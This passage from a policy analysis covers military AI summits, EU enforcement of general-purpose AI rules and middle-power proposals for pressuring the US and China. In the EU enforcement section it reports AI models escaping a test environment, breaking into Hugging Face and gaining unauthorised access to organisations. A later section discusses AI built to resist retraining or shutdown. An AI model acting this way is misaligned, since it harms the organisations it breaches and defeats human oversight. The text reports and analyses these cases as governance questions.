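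Members of the network could tell one another when AI systems fail or cause harm, which would require much less from developers than early access does. At the New Delhi panel, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called transparency and incident reporting the most important shared infrastructure for frontier safety. He said 25 organisations in nine countries had already submitted reports under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Southeast Asian governments have started their own AI safety network, which Malaysia promoted so that the work would outlast individual ministers. A joint incident system could begin with these groups. The American task force's demand for incident reports in October suggests that Washington might eventually contribute, although it may prefer to keep the most serious reports to itself.

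## The Dutch and South Korean summits on military AI

In February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on how armed forces should use AI. It followed a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse, which is much weaker than a treaty. Two more summits have followed under the name REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Each text was more practical than the one before, so the number of endorsements gives a rough measure of how much governments will accept.

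### From The Hague to A Coruña

| Summit | Document | Main commitments | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Humans stay responsible for decisions; states share lessons and write national policies | About 80 | Nearly 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Legal reviews, testing, human control over nuclear weapons | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Declined |
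| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Risk assessment before deployment, audit trails, incident reporting | 85 | 45 | Declined | Declined |

The attendance figure for The Hague is an estimate based on a Courthouse News report that twenty countries attended without signing. The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 points, and in most of them governments only recognise or acknowledge something. One point describes the underlying problem well by noting that an army that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause accidental harm.

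The Blueprint from REAIM (2024) was more specific. Governments affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, encouraged legal reviews, and committed to further talks on testing. They also agreed that this work should not hamper research and development. The Blueprint had 61 supporters (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024), and 96 countries attended the summit (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large*). Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the hosts did not invite it (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*). China attended but declined to endorse the text. The nuclear passage may not have been the obstacle, since two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

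The Pathways document from REAIM (2026) lists things an auditor could look for, including testing against defined uses, records of how a system behaved, training before operational use, and a senior official in charge of responsible AI. It also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence by name. But it leaves out nuclear weapons, which the Seoul text covered. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

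Seoul came within four states of the 65 that would make up a third of the UN's members. A Coruña reached 23%.

### An American declaration and two UN resolutions

The US government launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on the last day of the summit in The Hague. States that endorse it agree, among other things, that their forces should use AI lawfully and within a responsible human chain of command. American officials wanted the declaration to define irresponsible behaviour in "far more granular detail" than the Dutch and Korean document, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The declaration had 47 endorsements by November 2023, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

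The states that endorsed the declaration held one full meeting, in November 2024, and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, reports that this work paused when the US administration changed two months later. The declaration had the support of the world's strongest military, but no other government was in a position to continue the work. The Netherlands and South Korea have also changed governments since 2023, but their summits have continued. Spain hosted the third, and Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027.

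The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution, in 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the subject, and the United States voted for it. Only 31 states responded, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, suggest that governments have thought less about other military uses of AI than about autonomous weapons.

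The second resolution, in December 2025, arranged a three-day discussion in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed engagement on the topic outside the UN. Two months later in A Coruña, the United States declined to endorse a voluntary text outside the UN, so its dislike of the UN only partly explains its opposition.

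The Geneva discussion took place in June 2026 without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

A separate resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons had less support. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained when the full Assembly voted. The votes follow what each text would require, since nearly every state supported a meeting but fewer supported limits on nuclear systems.

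### Why endorsements fell

The fall in signatories was smaller than it first appeared. When the third summit closed, 35 countries had signed, but the number rose to 40 within three weeks and later to 45, according to the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some governments evidently needed more time. The organisers had also postponed the summit from September 2025, and RSIS thinks the delay led to some loss of momentum.

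That still leaves sixteen fewer endorsements than in Seoul. The total held steady when China dropped out in 2024, so a great power's withdrawal does not automatically reduce other countries' support. American withdrawal seems to have mattered more. Several people at A Coruña said that uncertainty about US-European relations made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The United States and its European allies had spent the previous weeks in a dispute over Greenland. The summits depend heavily on American allies. Of the 45 endorsing states, 24 belong to NATO, while Brazil, India and South Africa are not on the list.

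Firmer wording probably put off other governments. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Spain's list contains some evidence for this. The only EU members missing from it are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, and the first four were leaving the landmine ban that same winter. Yet all five had co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States voted against in December, which they would have had reason to avoid if they had mainly feared annoying Washington. But the Greenland dispute came between the two decisions, so the comparison is not conclusive.

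China's complaint was nearly the opposite. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Chinese analyst named Jin, who argues that principles such as "responsible use" are too vague and that nothing in the text offsets the lead of countries that started early. More detail might answer the objection about vagueness, but it could also drive away more of the governments that already find the text too concrete.

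Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, offered a third explanation, that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This is true of military AI in general, but it does not explain the list of signatories very well. Ukraine endorsed the text while at war. Britain also endorsed it, and plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). Nobody inspects the signatories, so signing gives an adversary no advantage. The race to adopt AI explains why the texts have stayed voluntary better than it explains who signed them.

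Harjani suggests that Kenya stop aiming for another declaration and instead set up working groups on particular problems, a permanent forum for companies, and more regional consultations. That would probably be more useful than a fourth text, though it would make progress harder to measure.

### Endorsement and conduct

A norm also has to affect what armies do, and the summits provide no way to check whether it does. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) argue in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* that a norm changes behaviour only if states can adopt it, verify compliance and enforce it. The REAIM texts meet the first condition. Secrecy makes compliance hard to verify, although Sweijs and Romansky think governments could overcome some of it with technical measures and open-source reporting. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a norm for its reputation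 but does not change its behaviour.

Recent wars are not encouraging. Cole and Wilkinson describe an American strike on a school during the 2026 war with Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data and human reviewers failed to catch the mistake. The United States had endorsed human oversight in both The Hague and Seoul. If the reports are right, a promise to keep humans involved is little evidence that they will have the time and information to catch such mistakes. In July a Russian drone operating without any human involvement killed three civilians in Ukraine. Russia has not endorsed any of the three texts.

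### Speed and responsibility

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes two ways of thinking about military AI whose supporters increasingly talk past each other. Supporters of capability acceleration see speed as the decisive advantage and measure success by how quickly new tools reach the forces. Supporters of responsible use put legal compliance and safeguards first and expect them to take years.

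Ariga's main example of the first is the US Department of War's 2026 AI strategy, which directs American forces to put frontier models into operational use within 30 days of public release. It also accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The main example of the second is the REAIM summits. The two groups use different vocabulary and meet in different places. Officials who want to deploy a tool within a month spend little time at summits about principles, and another declaration is unlikely to change that.

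Ariga proposes that America's security partners connect the two conversations, since they take part in both. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, founded the summits and also belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The partners could agree on common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting, and allow only systems that meet them into shared procurement and joint projects. They could also set standards for the data they pool, because one ally's badly kept data could corrupt a model that all of them use. The plan is attractive because it would turn safeguards into purchasing rules, which military officials and suppliers already know how to follow.

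But allies who depend on American systems may have little room to insist. Ariga acknowledges much of this problem. Forces that want to fight alongside the Americans need compatible equipment, which ties them to American software updates and testing. European operators of the F-35 fighter already worry that Washington could in effect ground their aircraft by withholding updates. With AI, allies could end up using systems that never went through the checks they had publicly endorsed. Cole and Wilkinson report similar anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch", but Britain still agreed a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September 2026.

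The United States also depends on its allies, since American AI relies on Dutch chip-making equipment and on Korean and Japanese industry. But withholding chip-making equipment would mostly affect the chips of later years, while a missing software update could matter to an ally within weeks. Many of these allies rely on the United States for their defence against Russia, China or North Korea. They are therefore most likely to get what they want on equipment they buy themselves, where an American supplier wants the contract, and least likely to change how American forces use their own equipment.

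### Lessons for frontier AI safety

The military and civilian problems increasingly involve the same models. If US forces adopt a frontier model 30 days after its release, testing before release is also a check on a military system. The Pathways document contains military versions of three of the candidate frontier norms: testing, incident reporting and human involvement. The 45 governments that endorsed it have accepted those ideas for their own armed forces, and would find it awkward to call the same ideas unreasonable for companies. However, they would have to use a different forum to argue for applying them to companies. Bruun and colleagues point out that the UN treats military and civilian AI separately, and limits its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue to non-military AI.

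The trade-off between content and signatures also applies to frontier AI safety. Just over two weeks after declining to endorse the military text, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had much less substance. A host that judges a summit by how many countries sign will be tempted to follow India's example.

CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that middle powers should continue the REAIM process however much or little the United States and China take part. This is reasonable advice for military AI, because nearly every signatory has armed forces whose conduct it can change. The Dutch army, for example, can test its own targeting software whatever the Pentagon does. But the advice is poor for norms that frontier developers would have to follow, since nearly all of those developers are American or Chinese.

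Armies and companies also face different pressures. A defence ministry worries mainly about losing a war, keeps its failures secret and has no foreign customers whose disapproval could hurt it. An AI company must answer to customers, investors and courts, and needs permission to sell in other countries. Middle powers therefore have more ways to influence companies than to influence foreign armies. But armed forces already have legal reviews and a chain of command, and no commander wants a weapon that ignores orders. Soldiers may therefore support the norm that people must be able to stop an AI system more willingly than companies competing to sell autonomous agents.

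In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance, and the US government banned the company from federal work and labelled it a supply chain risk. Ariga recounts that American forces still used its Claude model during the strikes on Iran. In this case the developer tried to set limits and its government punished it, whereas most proposals for frontier safety rely on a government to restrain a reluctant developer. A middle power that wants companies to refuse dangerous uses may have to make refusal affordable, for instance by giving contracts to companies that do so.

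## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break these rules. No other middle-power strategy has imposed a comparable legal obligation on American developers.

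### How a voluntary practice becomes a duty

Several leading developers tested their models and published safety frameworks before any law required it, partly because of promises they made in Seoul. A company can drop such a promise with few consequences. But once a government with a large market makes the practice compulsory, the company has to comply or risk losing its customers there. The EU can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

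The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends.

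Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay"
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and tampering.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

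The Act does not set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, points out that the Act also does not require outside evaluation. The incident-reporting rule has no fixed deadline, which makes it hard to prove that a company reported too late.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They finished in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

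Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. Its signatories keep a safety framework, assess dangers including weapons and loss of control, and agree not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. The chapter also sets a staged timetable for reporting incidents. In Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions, only the Code and a document from Britain's AI Security Institute provide for human uplift testing, which measures what a model adds to what a person could already do.

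Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to find another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere as signatories to the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or the three Chinese developers that made promises at Seoul.

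Chinese developers' absence is a bigger problem than Meta's. The Act still applies to them if they offer a model in the EU, but threatening to close the market works poorly when anyone can download the model for free, because Europeans would keep their copies and the developer might lose little revenue.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed other parts of the Act but left the four duties for systemic-risk models in place. Schwab and colleagues describe two other changes. Some providers now report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, with the same deadlines as before. The Commission also lost its power to give a code "general validity", which could have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it. Losing this power made the Code a weaker tool against companies like Meta, but did not relax what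 the Act itself requires of them.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the rules, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

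The office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their special duties. Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

The first hard case had already begun in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Euractiv's article on the first requests, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*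 (2026), the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

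Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption holds, the EU could be unable to regulate a model until it goes on sale there, even if the model is already attacking computers elsewhere while being tested in a Californian laboratory.

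The AI Office is also small. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Among the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in eleven jurisdictions, only the AI Office could act on its findings.

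### Does the Brussels effect reach frontier AI?

The "Brussels effect" is the claim that companies adopt a large market's rules worldwide because that is cheaper than running separate versions. The usual example is the EU's 2018 data protection law, the GDPR. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to maintain systems with weaker protections for other countries.

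Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views of whether this will happen with AI. Christoph argues that companies can more easily split compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere but giving only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be expensive. Both can be right about different duties. A developer that makes a model refuse to help with biological weapons will probably keep that safeguard everywhere, but it can easily send a risk report only to Brussels.

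Company practice offers little evidence that the EU's rules change what companies do outside Europe. Most of the companies' safety frameworks appeared in 2025, but the Seoul deadline, the EU's duties and California's law came the same year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic is a clearer case against such an effect, because it dropped its worldwide promise to pause training months after signing the Code, though the Code may still limit what it can offer in Europe.

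Laws elsewhere resemble the EU's, though they differ in important details.

| | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus tests of severity and of whether the model is state of the art |
| Main harms covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, violations of rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, serious crimes, above high thresholds for deaths or damage | Harm to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability |
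| Incident reporting by developers | Required | Required, with deadlines that depend on severity | No channel in the AI Basic Act |

CSIS compared nine American and international frameworks, including the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, a published version of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. This is real convergence, but only weak evidence of copying from the EU. An order President Biden issued in 2023 inspired the high American computing thresholds. CSIS also notes that the state laws that passed mirror what companies were already doing, while heavier proposals failed. The EU and the states may have drawn on the same company practices. Illinois has gone further than the EU by making outside evaluation compulsory.

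South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest parallel to the EU's rules. Both combine a computing threshold with a power to designate models, which no other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample does. But a model must meet all three of Korea's conditions, including a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would be presumed risky under the EU's rules but fall outside the Korean class. No Korean developer had crossed 10²⁶ by July 2026, so the duties for that class could at first apply only to foreign companies. In their summary, Schwab and colleagues find that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed count includes Article 30 of the Korean act, so Korea is at least a borderline case.

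### Companies and governments that resist

A company can also respond to European rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handled images as well as text from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, and Apple delayed AI features on its phones there. These decisions mainly concerned data protection and competition law, so they are little evidence of how burdensome the AI Act's safety duties are. But they show that developers will sometimes make European customers wait, which weakens the EU's threat to exclude them from its market.

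The US government can also restrict the supply of models, as it did in June 2026 with export controls on two of Anthropic's. The EU can set conditions for entering its market, but it cannot use that market to influence a developer whose own government forbids the sale.

Trade pressure might stop the Commission from using its powers at all. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and promised that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The first large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, since a few well-founded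 cases would teach companies more than many letters would, though the cases would probably all be against American firms.

The American government also opposes similar laws at home. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House wants a federal law that overrides them. CSIS suggests that Congress could build such a law from what the state laws already have in common. If Congress did, some of the practices in the EU's Code would gain the support of the United States, whose backing is critical to an international norm. A weak federal law would instead override the state laws that are the best American counterpart to the European rules.

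### What twenty jurisdictions have done

Schwab and colleagues examined what middle powers require. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills from nineteen countries and territories and the EU. They looked for provisions on the assessment of systemic risks, the evaluation of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents. They recorded searches that found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

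Nineteen of the twenty have at least one relevant document, though Chile and Nigeria have only bills. South Africa has none because it withdrew its draft policy in April 2026. Sixteen cover at least three of the four areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. The other 297 come mainly from guidance, strategies and unpassed bills.

Most of the binding rules also do not cover the developers. Britain has twelve binding provisions, but all are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Across the sample, 136 provisions deal with evaluation. Only six of these are binding, and ninety allow an organisation to test itself. Outside the EU, no developer in these jurisdictions has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

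The study has limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages they could read, and based some of their categories on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They also recorded each measure's legal form, which can understate its influence. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, shopping websites began to identify their chatbots as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. Governments can therefore change how businesses use AI without a large market or a new law, though a Chilean recommendation is much less likely to change how OpenAI tests a model.

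### Could smaller states copy the strategy?

Few middle powers could impose such rules alone. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted demanding duties for providers, but Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Chile's bill has stalled, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Even if a small country passed such a law, a developer could leave that market at little cost. Schwab and colleagues report that experts advise Switzerland to rely on the reach of the EU's act instead of writing its own. This costs little, and Swiss users probably benefit from any safeguard built into a model, but the Swiss government gets no right to see the company's reports.

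Anton Leicht, a critic of the whole approach, argues that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development and instead govern how people use AI. Most of the provisions in the study already govern use. This is reasonable advice for a country acting alone, but it does not address dangers that arise before a model is sold.

A group of middle powers would have better prospects if it borrowed the European rules instead of writing its own. Members could adopt the same computing threshold and require developers to give them the risk assessments and incident reports they already prepare for the AI Office. Complying would then take a company little extra work, and refusing would put a larger combined market at risk. Members could also share expert staff, whom most of them cannot afford alone, and other countries would find it harder to target a group with trade retaliation.

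Middle powers currently have little to align. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define some class of general-purpose AI, but fifteen of those define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Japan and Singapore prefer voluntary tools, so Asian governments would have to agree among themselves before they could join European ones. American allies might also hesitate to sign anything that the US government could treat as an attack on American companies.

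Incident reporting would be the easiest place to begin. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports about different models. If the same fault appeared in a Kenyan bank, a Brazilian court and a German hospital, each authority might treat it as a local failure. A shared office could spot the pattern and pass its evidence to the AI Office, which has the legal power to recall a model. The shared office would not need that power itself.

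## Proposals to put pressure on the United States and China

The EU can exert pressure mainly through access to its customers. Other middle powers supply things that AI developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as the machines that print advanced chips, and several writers have proposed using these to influence how the United States and China build AI. The success of each proposal depends on which governments would have to act, what they would lose by acting, and who would gain by refusing to cooperate.

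### What middle powers could withhold

Chatham House and Brookings describe most of the assets in the table.

| Asset | Main holders | What weakens it as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Existing chip factories could keep running without new machines |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Taiwan needs American support against China |
| Advanced memory chips | South Korea | South Korea is an American military ally |
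| Chip materials and production equipment | Japan, Germany | Buyers can develop other suppliers |
| Data from factories | Japan, South Korea, Germany | Matters more for robots than for general-purpose models |
| Energy and minerals | Gulf and Nordic states, Kazakhstan | Many countries compete to supply them |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France | People can move, and foreign companies can buy their employers |
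| Customers | EU, Japan, India | Washington may retaliate against restrictions |

The chip industry provides the strongest leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for Nvidia. Withholding chips or memory would take effect faster than withholding the machines, and could stall work on new data centres within months. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

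The governments that could act fastest also depend on the United States for their security. Washington could also retaliate within the same industry, because some American export rules cover equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, an American company.

Middle powers have used this kind of leverage before, but alongside Washington. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China, according to International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales*.

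Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives a less encouraging example. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. The United States would need much longer to replace ASML than South Korea needed to replace some chemicals, but even an unsuccessful threat would give Washington a reason to start looking for a replacement.

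Using export controls to pressure other countries could also damage the international agreements that limit trade in military technology. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that these agreements are based on shared security concerns and do not single out countries, so controls aimed at particular states undermine the agreements' legitimacy. A coalition could reduce this problem by applying the same safety condition to every country, but the US government would probably still see the controls as an attack.

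### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture have published the most ambitious plan. They want middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The summary *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* considers a country that can neither win the race to build superintelligence nor stop it. Such a country may have to ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally will respect its sovereignty after winning, a choice the summary calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even that would fail if the winner lost control of its AI. The summary concludes that most middle powers would be safer if nobody built superintelligence.

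The coalition would try to bring other states into a system for verifying that nobody was building artificial superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has drafted such a system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In that draft, the United States and China lead the agreement and are the first members of its executive council, which could later admit states with particular leverage over AI. ControlAI and Conjecture, by contrast, designed their plan for a world where the two superpowers do not want to take part.

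Members of the agreement would restrict trade in AI technology with outsiders and respond together to prohibited research with increasingly severe measures, going beyond economic ones in extreme cases. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that no country would take on its burdens while the group was too small to matter. As the group grew, countries outside it would come under more economic pressure, and eventually one superpower might join in order to isolate the other. This would resemble a norm cascade, except that economic pressure would largely replace legitimacy as the reason countries join.

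The population threshold would be harder to reach than the GDP one. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its population. Adding India alone would take them past 20%. Without India, they would need to add roughly the combined populations of Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico. Neither threshold measures control of the chip supply, so a coalition could qualify without Taiwan or South Korea and have much less leverage than its size suggested.

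Members would also have to withstand retaliation. According to Brookings, even a coalition that avoided confrontation might face American restrictions on chips, tougher terms for cloud computing, trade measures against its own chip industry, and pressure through military alliances. Under the ControlAI and Conjecture plan, members would act at the same time to spread the retaliation among them. But Washington could still offer better access to models or a firmer promise of defence to the first country to leave, and each government would then worry about being among the last to stay.

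Heavy penalties for leaving the coalition might help, provided the remaining members were willing to enforce them. Timing is a further problem. The plan's designers think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early, but that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept even complete economic isolation. Governments are most likely to make the sacrifices needed to apply this pressure once the danger is obvious, when the pressure may be least effective.

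The plan therefore makes sense only if many governments become convinced that superintelligence would be disastrous for their own countries. ControlAI is still trying to persuade people of this. In June 2026, its head, Andrea Miotti, called in the online magazine Persuasion (2026) for countries to ban superintelligence.

### Remaining useful to the United States

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and proposes that middle powers bargain for a share of the benefits. The plan mainly concerns democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries. It has two stages, and Davidson thinks success at either could be enough.

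In the first stage, these countries would preserve their economic and military power, mainly by securing access to frontier models on the same terms as American companies. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy stakes in the developers, use AI so widely that cutting them off would be costly, and support American foreign policy. They would also invest in factories, robots, batteries and chips, which become more valuable when combined with AI.

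Access might be enough because AI companies may not capture most of the wealth that AI creates. A model that designs a better engine is worth little without a factory, experienced workers and customers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Competition between developers could also keep prices low. Davidson presents this as the hopeful case, and in the pessimistic case the United States could end up producing 99% of world GDP.

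To back the bargain, middle powers could threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington withheld its models and Beijing offered its own. The threat would be more credible from a country far from China than from Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, which might be arming the country they most fear. The Netherlands could make it more safely, but it too depends on American protection through NATO. Each government would also have a reason to make a private deal with Washington, since the United States would give up less by offering a guarantee to one country than to all of them.

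In the second stage, the United States would build its superintelligent systems so that they refuse to help it attack or dominate other countries. Davidson argues that the United States could still become as rich and secure as it liked, and would gain cooperation by giving up something it may not want to do. As first steps, middle powers could ask what rules the US government's AI models follow and insist that military AI obey international law. They would have to start early, because their bargaining power would shrink as the United States pulled ahead.

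Davidson also gives reasons this may not work. A binding promise would have to survive American attempts to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it, so the United States would have to hand over a great deal of power to AI permanently. Inspectors could not verify that the promise would hold just by examining how developers had trained the model. They would have to judge who would win if people and other AI systems tried to overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting a civil war.

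The full version would also conflict with one of the candidate norms for frontier AI, that people should be able to correct or shut down a model. A system that nobody in Washington could switch off might protect Denmark from invasion, but it would be very dangerous if its developers had made a mistake. The demand for military AI to obey international law doesn't have this drawback. The governments that took part in the REAIM summits have already endorsed versions of it and could pursue it without the rest of the plan.

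The first stage would do less for safety than for prosperity. A government with billions invested in American AI companies would lose money if it pressed them to delay a model. But it might get better information and earlier warning of problems, particularly if it negotiated for these when it invested.

### The case for giving up on frontier development

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, advises middle powers not to try to steer frontier AI development. He argues that such attempts fail, damage the reputation of AI safety, and use up resources that could protect people in other ways.

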